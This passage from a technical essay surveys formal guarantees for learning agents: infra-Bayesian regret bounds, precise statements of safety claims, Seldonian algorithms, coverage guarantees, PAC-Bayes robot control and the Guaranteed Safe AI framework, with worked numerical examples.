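More detailed laws can solve this. The table shows the same reasoning for the square-free trigger, with a class that also contains finite-state laws. About 61 per cent of numbers are square-free, so the square-free sequence costs the agent about 6.08 coins per round, and the trigger adds one.

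| Law | Cost per round if the opponent produces as many 1s as possible | Cost per round if the opponent uses the trigger | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything may happen | 10 | 7.08 | 0 |
| 0 in every round divisible by 4 | 7.5 | 7.08 | 0 |
| 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9 | 6.67 | 7.08 | 0.41 |
| 0 in every round divisible by 4, 9 or 25 | 6.4 | 7.08 | 0.68 |

The third law excludes the trigger, although no law in the class describes the whole sequence. This improves on ordinary regret bounds, which would need an environment that produces the sequence. But the second law, though also true, isn't detailed enough. Nobody has shown how detailed the laws must be to cover the environments a real agent will meet, or whether that many laws would fit inside the agent.

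The Morse code problem also remains. An agent whose prior favours laws that make the promises true can reason that an opponent with so much control over the observations would simply produce 1s. It therefore concludes that the promise must be binding and plays Y.

### The hot stove

Matolcsi illustrates the remaining gap with an agent that has touched a hot stove many times and always burned its hand. One day the rain stops and the agent finds a coin in its pocket, and none of its laws accounts for this luck. The agent is now doing better than the worst case under every law it knows. Touching the stove would use up some of this surplus but still leave the agent with at least the reward that each law guarantees, so the regret bound no longer rules it out.

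Kosoy replied that an agent which touches the stove is exploring, which every learner has to do, and that exploration can look foolish, as early chemists' experiments must have. Matolcsi answered that this agent had already finished exploring the stove, and that it was strange for the weather to cancel what it had learned. Kosoy agreed that the bound permits this behaviour, but expected natural algorithms to avoid it. For example, an algorithm similar to UCB picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile.

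Kosoy then tried to exclude the behaviour with a stronger requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that is still optimal when the true law includes a little noise. Kosoy withdrew this requirement because several laws can be true at once, some more detailed than others, and there may be no single policy that is optimal for all of them. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior can never be sure that the stove always burns, so it may have to keep testing.

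Another proposal is to add laws such as "the stove burns, and everything else costs at most c coins per round on average". It is difficult to choose the period over which to average. If the period is 100 rounds, ever longer runs of good and bad luck will eventually violate the law. If it is the agent's whole life, the law has to refer to the discount γ, and the agent may be unable to test such laws in time. Matolcsi gives the example of a stove that burns the agent for half its expected life and then turns things to gold.

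Kosoy may be right about natural algorithms, but someone would have to prove it for a particular algorithm. A regret bound by itself applies to every policy that satisfies it, including those that touch the stove.

### Regret bounds for partly known environments

Appel and Kosoy show how quickly an agent can learn in this framework. Their laws, which they call models, assign to each action a convex set of probability distributions over observations, meaning a set that includes all mixtures of its members. The environment may use any distribution in the set, and which one it uses may depend on the whole history. Regret is defined as for other laws, with rewards between 0 and 1 summed over T rounds.

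For example, suppose a model requires only that arm 1 give a reward with probability at least 0.5 and arm 2 with probability at least 0.7. If arm 1 actually gives a reward with probability 0.9, "always arm 2" still has no regret under this model. If the class also contains the model "arm 1 gives a reward with probability at least 0.9", requiring low regret under every model rules out that policy. In general, an agent with low regret under every model in the class gets about as much reward as the most favourable true model guarantees.

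The algorithm forms its estimates by simulating a betting market. Each model has a bettor, who profits if the model is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. A pessimistic bettor profits if the market overestimates the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. A bettor who profited reliably would eventually have more than that total, which is impossible, so the predictions can't stay far from a true model or too optimistic for long. With 1,000 models, the total prediction error, measured as a squared distance between distributions, stays below about 10.6 with 95 per cent probability, however long the run.

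The algorithm then chooses its actions so that if it would earn too little under some model, its observations will soon distinguish that model from its estimate. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how well this can be done for a given class, with a tolerance ε for the difference between the model and the estimate. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the estimation errors grow slowly enough, regret grows more slowly than T. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below order T^q for any q less than 1.

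Appel and Kosoy apply this theory to two cases. The first is a version of linear bandits in which a few unknown numbers determine the permitted distributions for all actions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced this setting and proved a regret bound of order √T that grows with the square of the number of unknowns. Appel and Kosoy's bound grows linearly with that number.

The second case is episodic reinforcement learning with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where the environment can choose among several distributions for each move. The regret bound over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, while the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). With 10 states and 3 actions, the new bound is lower only after about 30 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms and putting rewards on the same scale. The algorithm is also not computationally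 efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) has since presented the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In a bandit with unknown probabilities and no justified prior over them, the agent had lower worst-case regret than standard agents. It handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes, so its hypotheses can't yet express a rule as simple as "the observations alternate".

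## How should a safety property of a learned agent be stated?

"The agent avoids harm in its environment" is a typical safety claim. Nobody could prove or refute it as it stands, because it leaves open the same choices that separate one regret bound from another. A provable version has to fix five things:

- whether it concerns one trained policy or the training procedure that produces policies
- the environments it covers, either as a class in which every member counts or as a distribution over which the claim averages harm
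- the source of each probability, such as the training data, the choice of environment, the policy's own random choices or events during a run
- the bound, including its constants
- the time span

In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) distinguish the probability that a given solution causes harm from the probability that an algorithm returns a solution that is likely to cause harm. Suppose a training procedure produces a harmless policy in 99 runs out of 100, and in the remaining run a policy that injures someone every day. The procedure is safe in 99 per cent of its training runs, but whoever uses the harmful policy will see an injury every day rather than on one day in 100.

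### Four versions of one claim

Suppose a robot carries boxes through a warehouse with two corridors. In environment L, the left corridor is empty and people work in the right one. In environment R, the corridors are swapped. Each round has one box to carry, and each trip through the corridor with people has a 1 per cent chance of injuring someone. The robot can stay where it is, and it can look with a camera before it moves. The camera shows the wrong corridor as empty once in 1,000 looks.

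Let Hₙ(π, ν) be the probability that policy π injures someone within n rounds in environment ν. The table gives four precise versions of the claim that the robot avoids harm.

| Version | Statement | Trivial policy that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | Hₙ(π, L) ≤ 0.01 for every n | Always take the left corridor |
| Per-environment | In both L and R, the share of rounds with an injury tends to zero | Take the left corridor for a billion rounds, then stop for good |
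| Average | 0.99·Hₙ(π, L) + 0.01·Hₙ(π, R) ≤ 0.01 for every n | Always take the left corridor |
| Uniform | Hₙ(π, ν) ≤ 0.01 for n = 10,000, in both L and R | Never move |

"Always left" satisfies the first version by luck. It also satisfies the average version, because R has a weight of only 1 per cent, so the average stays within the bound even if injury in R is certain. A bound of 0.005 would exclude this policy. The policy in the second row injures about 10 million people in R before it stops. The uniform version excludes all of these policies, but a robot that never moves satisfies it.

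The sensible policy of looking once and then taking the corridor that seems empty fails the uniform version. Its risk is 1 in 100,000 per round, which adds up to 9.5 per cent over 10,000 rounds. Over 1,000 rounds the risk is just under 1 per cent, so whether the policy is safe depends on the time span. If the robot looks twice, with independent errors, and moves only when both looks agree, the risk over 10,000 rounds falls to about 0.01 per cent. The robot then stays put in about one round in 500 and delivers about 99.8 per cent of the boxes.

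### The policy that does nothing

An agent that does nothing meets any safety condition that only forbids certain actions or their effects. Doing nothing can cause harm, since an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and a patient may die without treatment. Where doing nothing is harmless, the safety condition should be paired with a performance requirement, such as delivering at least 95 per cent of the boxes.

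The safety and performance requirements have to apply to the same policy in the same environments. In a warehouse without a camera, a policy that never moves is safe in both L and R, and a policy that always goes left delivers every box in both. No single policy is safe and also delivers every box in both environments.

The best policy that is safe in every environment of the class is a fairer benchmark for the robot than the best safe policy for each environment. In L, the best safe policy is "always left", which delivers every box. But without a camera, the robot cannot safely find out which corridor is empty, so no policy that meets the uniform safety bound can deliver more than a few per cent of the boxes on average. If even the best policy that is safe in every environment delivers almost nothing, the robot needs a sensor rather than more training.

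An agent that asks a mentor in every round is safe in a similarly useless way, so theorems about asking for help also bound the number of questions.

### Algorithms that may return no solution

Some learning algorithms have a built-in way of doing nothing. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies constraints of the form

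Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the training data, a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns, and g is a user-defined measure of undesirable behaviour. A solution is unacceptable if g is above zero. Only the data are random in the constraint, so the constraint is a claim about the training procedure. The designer looks for an algorithm that satisfies all the constraints and scores well on a separate objective.

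A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows.

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. From the first part, it chooses one candidate that it expects to perform well and to pass a safety test.
3. From the second part, it calculates an upper confidence limit on g for that candidate, for example with Hoeffding's inequality.
4. If the limit is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

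Only one candidate reaches the test, so the algorithm avoids the selection problem behind the Occam bound.

Thomas and colleagues note that an algorithm that always returns "no solution found" is Seldonian, and say the objective should give such an algorithm a low score. The performance requirement is therefore part of the problem, but only the safety constraints come with a guarantee. The approach suits cases with an existing method to fall back on, such as a patient's current treatment, but not cases where someone has to make a new decision straight away.

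In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's on average. Two Seldonian methods kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95 per cent.

In another experiment, algorithms adjusted insulin doses for simulated people with type 1 diabetes. The constraint prohibited a new dosing policy from increasing low blood sugar compared with the initial one. A standard algorithm often returned policies that did increase it, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Both experiments used approximate confidence limits, which need less data than limits from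 Hoeffding's inequality but rest on assumptions that are not exactly true. The insulin constraint also only compares the new policy with the initial one, so keeping a dangerous initial policy would satisfy it.

A further weakness comes from counting "no solution found" as safe. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals run a Seldonian algorithm with δ = 0.05, and that every candidate policy is slightly worse than the current treatment. As many as 50 hospitals may receive a new policy, and all of those policies would be harmful. The constraint still holds because the other 950 hospitals receive no new policy. A hospital that receives a new policy therefore can't conclude that the policy is 95 per cent likely to be safe.

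### Average and conditional guarantees

The hospitals' problem is that a guarantee over all cases need not hold for the cases that matter to a particular user. Statisticians study this with predictors that return a set of possible answers instead of one. A predictor has 90 per cent marginal coverage if its set contains the right answer in 90 per cent of all cases.

A predictor can achieve exactly 90 per cent coverage without looking at the case, by returning the set of all possible answers 90 per cent of the time and an empty set otherwise. Its output gives no information about any case.

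Marginal coverage also allows a predictor to be right about every common disease and wrong about every rare one. Conditional coverage is a stronger requirement, of at least 90 per cent coverage for each input separately. But the trivial predictor meets it too, because its random choice doesn't depend on the input. If the requirement must hold for every distribution of the data, no method can do much better than the trivial predictor.

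1. Suppose that inputs vary continuously, so no single input has positive probability, and that a method has 90 per cent conditional coverage for every distribution. It learns from 1,000 examples.
2. Pick any input x and any possible answer y, however absurd. Take a region around x so small that an example falls in it with probability one in a billion.
3. Imagine a second world that is identical except that y is the right answer throughout this region. The chance that any of the 1,000 examples reveals the difference is at most one in a million.
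4. In the second world, the method must include y for inputs in the region at least 90 per cent of the time. It almost always receives the same data in the first world, so it must include y there almost as often.
5. This applies to every answer y. On average, the method's set must therefore contain about 90 per cent of all possible answers.

The trivial predictor's set is exactly that large on average. If the answer can be any number, the average size is infinite. The argument would fail if we assumed that similar inputs have similar answers, because that assumption rules out the second world. Without such an assumption, people have to accept a guarantee weaker than conditional coverage.

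One compromise is to require coverage within each of several groups that the user names in advance, such as age bands. This is possible for every distribution if each group has enough examples. Suppose a group has nine examples that were not used in training, and the predictor allows a margin as large as its largest error on them. The error on a new case from the same group is equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors, so it exceeds the margin at most one time in ten. With only eight examples, the guarantee is only 8/9, so the predictor would have to return everything or randomise to reach 90 per cent. This method therefore needs at least nine examples per group, which limits 1,000 examples to at most 111 groups. The guarantee is still an average within each group, and the trivial predictor still satisfies it, so the user also has to ask for small sets.

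Another compromise is to require good results under the worst of a few distributions. In *Distribution-Dependent Rates for Multi-Distribution Learning*, Hanashiro and Jaillet (2023) study a learner that can sample from each of k distributions and must choose one of l decisions. In their simplest method, the learner takes the same number of samples from each distribution, scores each decision by its lowest average reward across the distributions, and picks the decision with the highest score. With T samples in total, the expected shortfall from the best worst-case reward is on the order of √(k ln(kl)/T). For ten hospitals, 1,000 diagnostic rules and 600,000 records, the shortfall is about 0.012 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, ignoring constants.

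They also prove a bound that depends on the gaps between decisions. If every other rule is at least 0.1 worse than the best one in its worst hospital, the expected shortfall in this example is below 10⁻³⁰. A user who doesn't know the gaps has to rely on the first figure.

### Robots in new surroundings

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, give a guarantee of the average kind for robots. A robot trains in N environments and must then work in a new one from the same distribution, without any practice there. The designer chooses a prior P₀ over policies before training. Training produces another distribution P, from which the robot draws the policy it uses. Costs lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training environments, every P satisfies

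C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N))

where C(P) is the expected cost in a new environment, Ĉ(P) is the average cost in the training environments, and KL is the relative entropy. As with the weights in an Occam bound, a poor prior loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. With 50 policies, a uniform prior, 1,000 environments and δ = 0.01, the square root is at most about 0.08.

In the first experiment, a simulated vehicle with a depth sensor steers among 20 to 40 cylinders, and the cost is 1 if it hits anything. The table compares a tighter version of the bound with the collision rate in 100,000 new environments.

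| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate, at most | Estimated actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The cost counts only collisions, so a vehicle that never moved would have a perfect score. This vehicle can't satisfy the bound that way because it moves at a fixed speed of 2.5 metres per second.

Majumdar and colleagues also trained a neural network to grasp objects with a robot arm. With 2,000 training objects, the guaranteed success rate on new objects was 70.6 per cent, and the arm succeeded on 82 per cent of 1,000 test objects. A network of the same design trained only to minimise the training loss succeeded on about 78 per cent and had no guarantee. A small drone trained in 1,000 simulated environments had a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 per cent. It succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights,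 which is encouraging, but with so few flights the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The theorem doesn't strictly cover those flights, because the real room did not come from the simulator's distribution.

These claims are unusually complete, and their limits are easy to see. The vehicle experiment covers five seconds. If the vehicle faced a new set of obstacles every five seconds, with an 8.8 per cent chance of a collision each time, it would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of getting through five minutes without one. The cost is an average over environments, so the vehicle might crash every time in the most crowded eighth of them and never in the rest. The claims also apply only to new environments drawn from the training distribution.

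The last condition can be relaxed a little. Majumdar and colleagues prove a version that covers every test distribution within a stated relative entropy of the training distribution. In their example, the test obstacles are larger on average than the training obstacles. With 5,000 training environments, the guaranteed success rate is 80.3 per cent, and the actual rate is about 91.8 per cent. But the relative entropy is infinite if the test distribution includes something that never occurs in training. For example, if no training environment has glass walls, the bound can't cover a building where some rooms have them.

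Later work has kept this form of guarantee. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) adds a guarantee that the controlled system remains stable. *PAC-DP* (2026) uses a PAC-Bayes bound to train diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise. The resulting policies succeeded more often than standard diffusion policies on benchmark tasks and on a real robot arm, especially with little training data. A review of robot learning, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), stresses that such guarantees depend on how the training data are generated.

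### When similar environments are not similar enough

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to whatever policies training produces, good or bad, but it doesn't ensure that training can find a good policy, even when the environments closely resemble one another.

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, study sets of environments that share their states, actions and transitions. Each run has H steps and a total reward of at most 1. The reward for any action differs between environments by at most an amount of order 1/H. One policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them, and each environment is easy to solve on its own. Even so, in the worst case an algorithm needs on the order of min{A^H, 2^d} queries to have an even chance of finding a policy whose average reward is within 0.25 of the best simple policy's. A is the number of actions and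 d the number of features describing a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and 50 features, that is about 10¹⁵ queries.

A policy that works everywhere is hard to find because each environment can have several good solutions, only one of which works in all of them. For example, a robot may have several acceptable goals in each task but only one common to all tasks, so solving one task usually leads it to a goal that is useless in the others. In the hard example, there are A^H possible paths, and the algorithm can't identify the common one until it has tried it. If the rewards differed between environments by much less than 1/H per step, the total difference over a run would be small, and a policy that was good in one environment would be good in all of them.

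Generalising becomes feasible under the stronger condition that the shared policy is nearly optimal from every state, not just from the start. Malik and colleagues give an algorithm for environments with the same deterministic transitions. At each step, it picks the action with the highest average value over a sample of environments. With two actions, 20 steps, an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their theorem requires about 295,000 sampled environments per step. This number grows only polynomially with the length of the run.

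A claim that an agent will be safe "in environments similar to those it trained in" needs a definition of similarity. A good common policy can be hard to find even when the environments' rewards differ only slightly, so small differences in rewards are not a sufficient definition, though they seem a natural one.

### World models as environment classes

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a general form for safety claims about AI systems, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier either proves that the system meets the specification in the model or bounds the probability that it does.

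The world model determines the environment class. A single model gives a claim about one environment, a set of models gives a uniform claim, and a distribution over models gives a claim about the average. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches from level 0, where the assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data, to level 4, where someone has proved that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. At level 5 there is no model, and the specification must hold in all possible worlds.

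Level 5 can't work for claims about events outside the system, because any action, including doing nothing, leads to disaster in some possible world, just as every policy does badly in some environment. Level 5 can work for claims about the system's own outputs, such as that a program never prints a password. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this kind of limit and suggest combining levels, for example by using level 5 for sensors and weaker models for social behaviour.

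People are too complex for a model of them to be both accurate and understandable, so one proposal is to list a set of possible behaviours and check the specification for each one. The model for a self-driving car might allow pedestrians to walk in any direction at up to three metres per second. With a larger set, the assumption is safer but fewer policies pass. If pedestrians may appear anywhere at any speed, only a parked car can pass.

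Their definition of a guaranteed safe system requires only that the system meet its safety specification, so a system that never acts could qualify. Their examples avoid this by including useful work in the specification. A household robot must clean and fetch things as well as avoid hurting people. A self-driving car must meet a full specification in listed scenarios and a smaller core specification elsewhere. Monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold and trigger backup actions if they don't. This addresses the possibility that the true environment may lie outside the class, provided the monitors detect the problem in time.

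Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that the world is too complex for any sufficiently accurate model, and give three replies.

The first reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 10,000 steps, this lower bound is 99 per cent for ε = 0.000001 but only 37 per cent for ε = 0.0001. The difficulty is then estimating ε. An estimate from past data assumes that the future resembles the past, as a test does.

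Their second, less convincing reply is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate models are possible. But a system carrying out a harmful plan only has to predict the results of one course of action, which it can choose for its predictability, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. Humans may also be unable to inspect the system's model, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect a tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability.

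The third and strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Suppose that a self-driving car covers a million miles without an accident, and that other drivers then become more aggressive around such cars. The test result no longer applies, but the engineers couldn't tell that from the result itself. If the assumption about other drivers is part of a written model, a monitor can check it. Dalrymple and colleagues go further and argue that if no sufficiently accurate model is possible, then presumably nobody can ensure that the system meets the specification. That seems too strong for modest levels of assurance, since PAC-Bayes control bounds a robot's failure rate without an explicit model of the distribution of environments. However, it requires a way to run the robot in sample environments, and it assumes that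 new environments come from the same distribution.

The third component, the verifier, is difficult for a different reason, which is that proofs about software take a great deal of expert work. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that AI systems will do much of it. However good such systems become, their proofs will be about the model, so even a flawless proof that the warehouse robot is safe in L doesn't protect the people in R.

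### Would a proof about the actual world be enough?

Harm can occur only in the actual world, so it may seem unnecessary to require safety in a whole class of worlds. If the designer knows that the robot is in L, "always left" is a good policy, and the injuries it would cause in R don't matter. Its success would not be luck, because the designer chose it based on evidence. Engineers reason this way when they verify a program for a chip whose behaviour they fully know.

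The difficulty is knowing the actual environment, which includes knowing the results of actions that nobody has taken. The laws of physics are not enough. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic to humans also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply. Someone who knew the environment completely and had enough computing power could work out a good policy in advance and wouldn't need a learning agent.

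Designers usually have evidence that rules out some environments and leaves a set C of others. Suppose their method of constructing C includes the actual environment at least 99 per cent of the time, and the agent's probability of causing harm is at most 1 per cent in every member of C. The overall probability of harm in the actual environment is then at most 2 per cent. The calculation needs a uniform bound over C, even though it concerns only the actual environment, because nobody knows which member of C is the actual one.

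A per-environment guarantee can't replace the uniform bound, because it doesn't limit how long the agent takes to become safe. Better evidence shrinks C, which lets more useful policies meet the bound. For example, if the evidence leaves only L, "always left" meets it.
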